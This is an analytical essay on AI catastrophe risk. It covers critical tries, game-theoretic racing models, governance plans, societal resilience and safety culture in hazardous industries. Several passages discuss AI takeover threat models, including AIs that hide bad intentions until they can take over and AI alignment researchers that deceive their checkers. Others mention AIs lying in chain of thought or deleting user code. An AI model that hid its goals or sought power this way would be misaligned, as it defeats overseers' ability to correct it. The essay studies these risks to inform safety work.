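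The example bears on gradual AI progress because the vapours built up gradually, and a fault in a slow process can go unnoticed until nobody can repair it. Yudkowsky adds that a shoe company gets many attempts at designing a good shoe but usually only one at staying in business, so a project made of many survivable steps may still have only one chance to succeed as a whole. He and Soares say in *What if AI is developed only slowly* that their predictions are about where AI development ends up rather than the path it takes. Even if AI kept improving slowly, they would expect people to hand over more and more power until some group of AIs could take the rest.

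This changes the earlier 20-step example, in which every fault that got through was fatal and the careful developer had an 82% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 23% for the careless one. If mistakes at the first 19 steps are survivable, only the last step counts. If the final system has a 90% chance of a dangerous fault and both developers' tests catch only 10% of faults, the careful developer has about a 19% chance of success and the careless one about 14.5%. Care makes little difference here because both developers' tests miss most faults, but critics of the argument dispute that tests would become this ineffective.

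### How much carries over

Carlsmith examines the idea in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He says AIs have a decisive strategic advantage if they could disempower all of humanity by trying. A single AI might have this advantage, or several might have it if they coordinated. Many AIs might also disempower people without coordinating, by seeking power at around the same time or over a longer period. He thinks society should try to prevent any single AI from having a decisive advantage, by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. But that defence may depend on other AIs, which could then take over together.

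A critical try is hard to avoid if developers keep building stronger systems, but that alone doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since it could contain a deadly poison, and that astronauts landed on the moon on the first attempt. Their engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The worry is that AI developers won't be able to do the same, because no safe conditions will be similar enough.

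Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay reached much the same conclusion: nearly everyone thinks that weaker systems teach something about stronger ones, and the disagreement is about how much. One commenter complained that the essay's arguments couldn't settle that question. Another argued that having only one try doesn't determine the odds of success, using Yudkowsky's own example of France, which fell in 1940 after German troops came through the Ardennes forest. Germany also had only one try, and it won.

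Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on AI safety at OpenAI, expects many lessons from weaker AI systems to apply to more powerful ones. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he objects to drawing a sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. In the comments, he compares AI systems to a long series of Bobs who go from intern to manager to mayor before anyone puts one in charge of a country. To surprise everyone at the end, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work. Barak thinks it much more likely that people will see increasingly serious failures along the way, though he admits they might explain those failures away. In that case, humanity would have had many chances to correct course and missed them all, and developers' competence would have mattered a great deal.

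Yudkowsky replied that lessons from the first situation must still carry over to the second, even if the change between them is gradual. A further comment describes how they could fail to carry over even if capabilities rise smoothly. AIs might learn to hide bad intentions reliably at one level of ability and become able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs that lie badly, which may differ in important ways from those that lie well. Nobody knows how far apart the two levels are. Barak is probably right about the warnings if they are close together, but if they are far apart, a long period without warnings would be very weak evidence of safety.

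Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's case lacks testable evidence. This is fair for the last step, because nobody would survive testing it, but researchers can test whether lessons carry over between the earlier steps. They could fix their methods on one generation of models, write down how they expect the next to fail, and then check. If their predictions stayed correct through several large gains in ability, the argument that developers get only one try would be weaker. It would also be weaker if the faults in strong models were mostly carelessness or attempts to please a grader, because a model with those faults wouldn't necessarily resist correction.

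Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change people's expectations. One commenter wanted models that almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities, with failures including lying in their chain of thought or deleting a user's code. They would also have been impressed by a complete human explanation of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, though probably not enough to change their overall view. These are reasonable tests of whether developers have mastered the easier problem, but passing them wouldn't show how a model would behave once it could win a conflict with humans.

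Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will heed the evidence in any case. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't realise that mercury is poisoning them. Their doubt is a prediction about competence, so companies could prove it wrong by investigating early failures properly.

### Reckless companies can be good at building AI

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that companies too careless to make AI safe will also be too careless to make it powerful. They argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing managers played down known flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies are still large players in competitive industries. In AI, they cite a July 2025 headline about Elon Musk's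 xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract while a version of its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

These examples don't show that recklessness generally helps companies succeed, since Volkswagen and Boeing were already giants and careless firms that went bankrupt tend to be forgotten. But Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that a company can be both reckless and capable, because one such company could be enough to cause a disaster. Training a powerful model and checking it also take different skills, and customers notice the first much sooner. Some careless companies will no doubt ruin their training runs and fall behind, but it would be unwise to count on all of them doing so.

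They don't exempt the more cautious companies. In their view, people praise Anthropic mainly in comparison with its competitors, and in an ordinary industry, no one would admire a company for its restraint while it risked billions of lives.

### Where the replies stop short

Carlsmith leaves open how hard the problem is, and in his model from the first section, competence has some value whenever the answer is uncertain. This is true even for someone fairly pessimistic, who is 90% sure that the problem is very hard and gives the other 10% to the middling case. With the success rates used earlier, a careful developer has a 12.5% chance of success, about three times the roughly 4% chance of a careless one.

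Several people who take the danger seriously reject the view that disaster is so likely that care is almost worthless. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AIs might take over but disputes that the chance is above 98%. Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, denies that humanity is doomed just because nobody has solved the alignment problem yet. These doubts do not make it sensible to go ahead. A developer with a 12.5% chance of success should not build the system if it has any way to wait. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argued that even people who doubt its main claim should see a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered, correctly, that the book argues for far more than 10%, though even a 10% chance would be alarming.

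Another reply is that AI systems can help developers solve the problem. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, relies heavily on early AI systems doing safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to deceive the people checking its work. Those people also can't reliably tell good solutions from bad ones. If they keep rejecting plans with flaws they can see, they may end up with a plan too complicated for them to find its flaw. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* adds that companies would be using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty.

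These objections are weaker if much of the work consists of smaller tasks with checkable results, such as building tests or repairing known faults, than if the problem needs one brilliant theory. Automated researchers have already had some success at repairs. A commenter on *The Problem* also asked whether three years of working with nearly human-level AIs would change MIRI's conclusion, and argued that it would at least make the chance of a takeover much harder to analyse. Developers would still need to be competent enough to know when to trust their AI assistants, and they would need that competence earlier.

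Another response to the high bar is to raise developers' competence, but companies can hire guards and buy computers more easily than they can acquire an alignment mindset. Yudkowsky's list can be read as instructions for raising competence, and in 2017 he suggested that a rich donor might try by building a new organisation around the OpenAI researchers who passed a screening. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because whoever organised it would have to pick out the few real experts from many people with reasons to oversell their own ideas. The experts would then need the power to reject every proposal, perhaps for years.

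MIRI therefore wants an international halt, beginning with an "off switch" that would let governments shut down the most advanced AI projects. It thinks alignment might take several generations of researchers. A very competent company could help by recognising that it isn't ready and stopping, but MIRI points out that this wouldn't prevent less cautious companies from carrying on.

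## The view that competition and outside institutions matter more

Some researchers think the central fact about AI safety is MIRI's last point, that one company's decision to stop wouldn't stop its competitors. In their view, rivals, investors and laws largely determine a company's safety culture. A developer that delays a model by three months loses three months of sales, so it has less money for its next training run. Investors and engineers may leave for a competitor. Unless the law penalizes carelessness, the company gains little from the delay, and managers who keep asking for delays will probably lose influence.

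Company leaders sometimes describe their own position this way. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. This is weak evidence of what either man would do, since a leader who didn't want to slow down could say the same thing.

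Gradual progress may prolong the competition between AI companies. Each small step gives a company a better model to sell, and the sales help pay for the next step. The added risk at each step may look small compared with the added profit, even if the total risk is one that no company would have accepted at the start.

### A race with one decision

The best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect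 on the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a weak team usually can't catch a strong one by dropping its precautions.

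Suppose that µ and e are both 1 and that nobody knows how capable either of the two teams is. Both begin with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 1 to the team, so it gains about 0.01. It also accepts a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, an expected loss of about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to cut safety, and so does the other team.

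As they keep cutting, a win becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005 and cost it 0.005, so both teams stop there. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team still wins half the time, so both would have been better off if they had stayed at complete safety. For any number of teams that don't know their capabilities, the equilibrium is:

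s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks, and the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises to 67%. The chance is the same if everyone knows both capabilities. The stronger team then always wins, but to do so it must limit its safety level to the size of its lead over the other team, which averages a third. The table applies their formulas to this example and three variations.

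| Teams | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", more teams and more hostility between them usually increase the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. The paper suggests encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners gains little.

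The percentages depend on invented values, so they are useful mainly for showing the direction of each change's effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster would hurt every company equally. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a company that finds a fault early may avoid months of repairs. Above all, it includes only one race, in which each team makes one decision about safety. Teams can't earn money along the way, learn from an accident or decide to slow down because a rival has.

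### What changes when there are many steps

*To regulate or not* (2019), an early attempt to add repeated steps, modeled teams that had to complete many rounds of development. Safe teams used extra resources and moved more slowly than unsafe ones. But only the team that ignored safety was at risk, so the model did not include a disaster that harmed everyone.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a long contest between two firms in which a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below this level, but once either firm goes above it, disaster can strike at any time. Staying level with it is called pacing,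 which closely resembles what Carlsmith means by keeping the capability frontier within the safety range.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g × (α − β). In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the safe level. The result depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

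lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

The lower cutoff is the growth that both firms give up by pacing together. If λ is below it, the firms find racing worth the risk and can't sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, each firm will pace if it expects the other to respond in kind, but will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

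One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.4, the danger is too low to make pacing last. But if the firms race for five units of time, their chance of avoiding disaster is only about 14%, and it keeps falling as they continue. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that gradual progress will be safe, because a risk can be small enough at every moment to justify going on and still make an eventual disaster almost certain.

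Safety research can change the firms' incentives. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a danger of 0.4 is enough to make pacing stable. The firms give up little by moving at the safe speed when it is nearly full speed. In the model, safety knowledge improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, frontier developers do much of the research, so their skill at it could affect how hard they compete.

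Developers' skill at measuring danger also matters. The firms in the model know λ, but real developers have to estimate it. If the true value were 1.2 and their tests revealed only a third of it, they would behave as if it were 0.4 and race. Better tests could make restraint profitable without any change in developers' values.

The two models differ on whether safety improves when firms know more about each other. In the one-decision race, knowing that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut safety. In the longer contest, each firm can hold back because cheating would lead the other to race, but this works only if firms can detect cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for longer. Today's developers make repeated decisions, so the second model probably fits them better. If so, secrecy around unreleased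 models is itself a safety problem.

*Racing to Ruin* adds each firm's suspicion that its rival might never stop. In this model, a firm that stops can't start again. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have stopped had they trusted each other. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. At this level, being able to see quickly when a rival stops can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that a company's good intentions do little to slow a race unless its rivals can check them.

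*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It concludes that if coming second is bad enough, players will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind still earns something, so a high enough risk can deter both firms from racing. The current AI market is closer to this second model, since several companies earn money at the same time. But leaders who believe that the first superintelligence will give its owner everything may still race however large the risk. Whether a company's leaders believe this depends partly on its culture.

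According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, but critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

### Buying time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will exists to address this risk. More political will means more time for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

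| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead for American developers | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none |

He also describes a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the best remaining option is to build political will. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

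That 68-point difference between Plans A and E reflects both government action and effort inside the companies, so it can't be attributed to governments alone. Under Plans A and B, governments provide time that no company could get by itself. The differences between C, D and E depend more on how hard people inside the companies try. Plan C requires both a lead, whose length depends on rivals, and a company willing to spend it on safety. Even the most conscientious developer can't do nine months of safety work with a two-month lead, and a careless one may use a longer lead to get further ahead.

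The writer Scott Alexander explains the limit on Plan C in *Against SURA* (2026). Companies that take alignment seriously can agree to pause together, but only until the nearest company that doesn't is about to catch up. He thinks they should spend this time on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, then release their own system at the last possible moment, a plan he admits is dangerous. He rejects the position named in the title, that careful companies must stop on their own and raise awareness whether or not anyone else stops. In his view, that would give up the backup plan for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

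Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that a few months would be enough. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warns of hidden faults and expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to redo a training run with a different design. Some safety measures will take extra time even when they work.

His group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a detailed version of Plan A in *AI 2040* (2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing. Developers publish their research, which would make unsafe practices easier to see and weaken the incentive to hide a lead. If the deal collapses, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, to avoid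 a compute overhang.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the checking is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Even so, his team gives Plan A or something like it only a 5% to 20% chance, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if it happens. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan needs political leaders to adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028, although many of them treat AI and China as unrelated issues. The same reader thought a government that did accept this view might take over the AI companies. Safety would then depend on the government's competence.

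Greenblatt thinks Plan A is much safer, but he recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. Someone can believe that outside conditions make the biggest difference and still think that improving a company is more useful. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of an international deal, and that the risk of catastrophe is 15% with a deal and 50% without one. Doubling the chance of a deal would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 percentage points. Better work inside companies that cut the risk without a deal from 50% to 40% would reduce it by 9 points.

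### One careless developer

Companies under similar competitive pressure behave differently, so competition doesn't determine everything. Some have delayed models over safety concerns while others have weakened earlier pledges, and outside assessors give them different grades. The economic models also allow for such differences. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cares about disaster only because it ends profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

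A small change to the one-decision race gives a similar result. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team is equally hostile. Suppose instead that one of the two teams in the first example doesn't care who wins, while the other still thinks losing is as bad as disaster. The first team chooses complete safety, even though this lowers its score. The second team now has an advantage, so it has less need to cut corners, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. One team's attitude matters a great deal here, partly because it changes how the other team behaves.

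The remaining 12% comes entirely from the less careful team, which is the basis for the reply that one careless developer may be enough for a disaster. The reply is even stronger if several developers can each cause one. Suppose five companies build dangerous systems, and four each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe while the fifth has a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 65%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies raises this to 67%, while halving it at only the careless one raises it to 78%.

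A better safety culture at four AI companies might not change how a fifth behaves, whereas a law that applies to all five could. Careful companies can share their methods, but a competitor that doesn't want to spend time on safety can ignore them.

But a careless company can stay in business without being at the frontier, and it might fail at a level of capability that a careful leader got past safely. *Racing to Ruin* is therefore too optimistic about followers, because it treats only the leading firm's technology as affecting the risk. Still, a careless company two years behind the leader is less of a threat than one two weeks behind, because the longer delay gives the leader more time to publish a warning or find a fix, and gives others more time to get better AI to defend themselves with.

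If a leader slows down, its rivals may slow down too. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. If he is right, rivals would have less work to copy when a leader slows down, though those that do their own research would be affected less.

### Surviving the failures that get through

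Another way to deal with careless developers is to make their failures less harmful by building societal resilience, the ability of people and institutions to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is more resilient to a cyberattack, whichever company built the AI that attacked it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. On this view, making models behave well is only one part of a sensible defence, because someone will always have access to a model that behaves badly. They complain that both AI's most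 enthusiastic promoters and some of its strongest critics pay too little attention to what happens after a company builds a powerful system.

Kapoor and Narayanan had developed much of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt AI decades after researchers invent the methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation where people might use them. They cited a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

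Hospitals could discover that failure and limit the damage because they had doctors who didn't depend on the tool. Outside institutions therefore have a role that even a competent developer can't fill, since it can't reproduce every hospital in its own tests. In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the two may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035 but thinks they underestimate how far AI could change human life. If AI systems could take over, slow-moving hospitals would offer little protection.

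The disagreement therefore depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues think a gap is growing between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This result covers only the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat such tests regularly because models are improving quickly.

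For failures that society can survive, resilience makes it matter less which company fails. Suppose that in the earlier 20-step example, better defences prevent half of the faults that get past a developer from becoming disasters. The careful developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 82% to 91% and the careless one's from 23% to 49%, so the gap shrinks from 59 percentage points to 42.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) separately argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI. A government can begin building resilience without an agreement with China or the cooperation of any AI company. But it needs time to replace old software and train people for emergencies, and a faster race leaves less time between generations of models.

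## What other hazardous industries show about safety culture

Resilience limits the damage when a developer fails. A few organisations that run dangerous technology seem to fail very rarely, even though they work quickly with complicated equipment and can't risk a disaster in order to learn from it. If AI companies could become like them, careful developers would have a much better chance of making gradual progress safe. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good habits explain these safety records and whether other organisations can copy those habits.

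### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Accident researchers usually start with a disaster, but the Berkeley group wanted to know why organisations that seemed likely to have disasters hadn't had any. They called these high-reliability organisations.

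Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe how aircraft carrier crews launch and land planes on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. Many of the sailors are about 20, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking person on deck who sees certain dangers must stop everything without asking a superior first. Nobody punishes a sailor who stops operations and turns out to be wrong.

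Before each deployment, an aircraft carrier's crew spend weeks handling single aircraft and many more weeks working with gradually fuller decks. This is close to what optimists hope AI developers will do, and it works only if the crew finish each stage. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

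Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarized the research as five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). Staff treat a small error as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. They distrust simple explanations, especially when a new event looks familiar. They pay close attention to front-line work, and they build their ability to recover from errors they fail to prevent. When something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

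The main example is a fire that a crew in New Mexico lit in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of overgrown land. The crew's leader had rated the job's complexity with a scale that someone had posted online by mistake. It scored each factor 1, 2 or 3, while the correct scale used 1, 3 or 5, so a job of moderate to high complexity looked low to moderate. He wasn't qualified to lead a high-complexity burn, which would also have needed more people on standby. Nobody at five federal agencies had noticed that the scale was wrong. The fire escaped, destroyed 235 homes and caused $1 billion in damage. The fictional AI company in the first section made much the same error when its staff ran a valid test on the wrong model.

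Roberts describes several weaknesses of this research in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Most researchers still choose organisations they already consider reliable and then study what those organisations do. Without a comparison group, they can't tell which habits matter, because unreliable organisations may have some of the same ones. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a high-reliability organisation, and the term has become a marketing label. Roberts adds that all three original organisations took many years to become so reliable. The US government passed its first air safety law in 1926, about sixty years before the Berkeley group began its research.

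### Accidents that good habits can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will occasionally fail disastrously however well people run them, because they combine two properties. One is complex interaction, which means parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means each event quickly triggers the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

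Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was small, and the operators' response made sense given what they believed. He also warned that extra safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding parts that interact.

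Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to improvise, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can work out what is happening. He doubted that one organisation could provide both. The carrier crews are the best counterexample, since they switch between a strict hierarchy and a much flatter arrangement several times a day.

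AI development has complex interactions, because a change to one grader can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. How tightly coupled it is depends partly on the developer. Staff have plenty of slack if they train a model, audit it and rewind the training if necessary, as Bowman proposes, but very little if they let thousands of AI agents change the company's code faster than anyone can read the changes. Even if Perrow is right that culture can't prevent every accident, a developer can choose the less dangerous of these ways of working.

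The two theories are hard to test against each other. When a reliable organisation has an accident, supporters of one theory can say that its good habits had lapsed, while supporters of the other can say that it had only been lucky until then. In 2001, the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. Its sonar operator hadn't questioned the captain's actions, although his job required him to. An article published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) concluded that the submarine had gone from high to low reliability within hours. If so, reliability can be lost too quickly to be much help in deciding beforehand which organisations to trust.

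### The Columbia inquiry

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth 16 days later, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

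Foam had been hitting space shuttles for 22 years before Columbia's last flight. Because the shuttles had always survived the strikes, managers came to regard them as a maintenance problem. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits the sociologist Diane Vaughan with naming this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an abnormal event as normal. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers tried to find out how badly foam had damaged the wing, but managers saw no need for pictures of it. They also assumed, without studying the question, that nobody could do anything about serious damage.

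NASA told the investigating board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that dissenting opinions had difficulty reaching the top. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and one official had four overlapping safety roles, so he was expected to give an independent assessment of his own work.

The board used both theories and thought neither fitted the accident completely. It found high-reliability theory extremely useful as a description of the culture NASA should have, and worried that managers who think accidents are inevitable will accept risks they could have avoided. It took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection can create new problems. On the whole, the case supports the high-reliability researchers. The foam was a known problem and engineers were asking about it at the time,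 so nobody needed to foresee a strange interaction between distant parts.

But the case also shows how hard it is to keep a good culture. NASA had reorganised its safety work after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Part Two of the report, *Why The Accident Occurred*, NASA's old habits had returned by 2003, including schedule pressure and safety staff who didn't speak up. The programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. In September 2001, a senior NASA official told Congress that the shuttle's risk had fallen to less than a fifth of its earlier level.

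The space shuttle's 87 safe flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters made it easy to believe that the shuttle had become safer, but they were weak evidence of that. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. If every flight had carried a risk of two in 113, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about one in five. Dozens of model releases without a disaster are likewise weak evidence that an AI developer has become safer.

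The board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy programme's leaders encourage bad news and minority opinions, its director serves for at least eight years, and more than 5,000 of its staff have studied the Challenger accident. Engineers who aren't responsible for cost or schedule set its technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap, but the board had good reason to recommend that people outside the NASA programme's chain of command control its safety requirements.

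### How researchers measure safety culture

NASA's briefings described a better culture than the one investigators found, so researchers can't rely on official descriptions. They can interview staff, watch them work or study what they report, but each method has problems. People may give the approved answer in an interview or behave better while someone is watching. Observation also takes a long time, and the Berkeley group did much of theirs at sea. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because the researchers didn't know enough about the work to ask good questions. Anyone who studies an AI company from outside will probably have the same difficulty.

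Near-miss reports describe events that could have caused harm but didn't. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists near-miss investigation as a basic tool of industrial reliability, along with statistics, failure analysis and maintenance planning. But the number of reports is hard to interpret, because a sudden rise may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest. Even injuries often go unreported, up to two-thirds of them according to one US government audit.

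A well-known scale, which began with the sociologist Ron Westrum, ranks organisations mainly by how they treat bad news. Later versions usually have five steps. In a pathological culture, people hide problems and managers punish whoever mentions them. A reactive organisation takes safety seriously after an accident, and a calculative one relies on procedures and paperwork. A proactive organisation looks for problems before they cause harm. In a generative culture, everyone does this as part of their ordinary work, and managers want to hear bad news. The invented AI company whose engineer has learned to keep her doubts to herself is near the bottom of this scale, even though it has a respectable safety framework. Someone who scored it from its published documents would probably put it higher.

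Staff surveys are the most common way to assess safety culture. They measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. A typical question is whether managers care about safety when work is behind schedule. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), which compared surveys written for one industry with general ones, found little consensus among researchers on which kind to use. An AI company would need at least some questions of its own, such as whether staff feel able to delay a launch over an odd test result.

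### Whether a better climate means fewer accidents

When workers call their workplace unsafe after getting hurt, their survey answers reflect past injuries and may not help predict future ones. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies that measured safety climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, combined 53 results. In the table, a negative correlation means a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries.

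| What came first | Whose perceptions | Results combined | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate, then injuries | Groups | 11 | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then climate | Groups | 10 | −0.29 |
| Injuries, then climate | Individuals | 32 | −0.16 |

Injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. An earlier meta-analysis, which didn't separate groups from individuals, found a stronger relationship when climate was measured before injuries (−0.33) than when it was measured after them (−0.22). Together, the two results suggest that climate surveys do more than reflect past accidents.

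A correlation of −0.24 is real but modest. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 58% of groups with an above-average climate would go on to have fewer injuries than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The relationship varied widely between workplaces and may be absent in some. The most dependable predictor was whether employees thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30. These correlations don't prove that climate prevents injuries, because a wealthy company might have both happier staff and better equipment.

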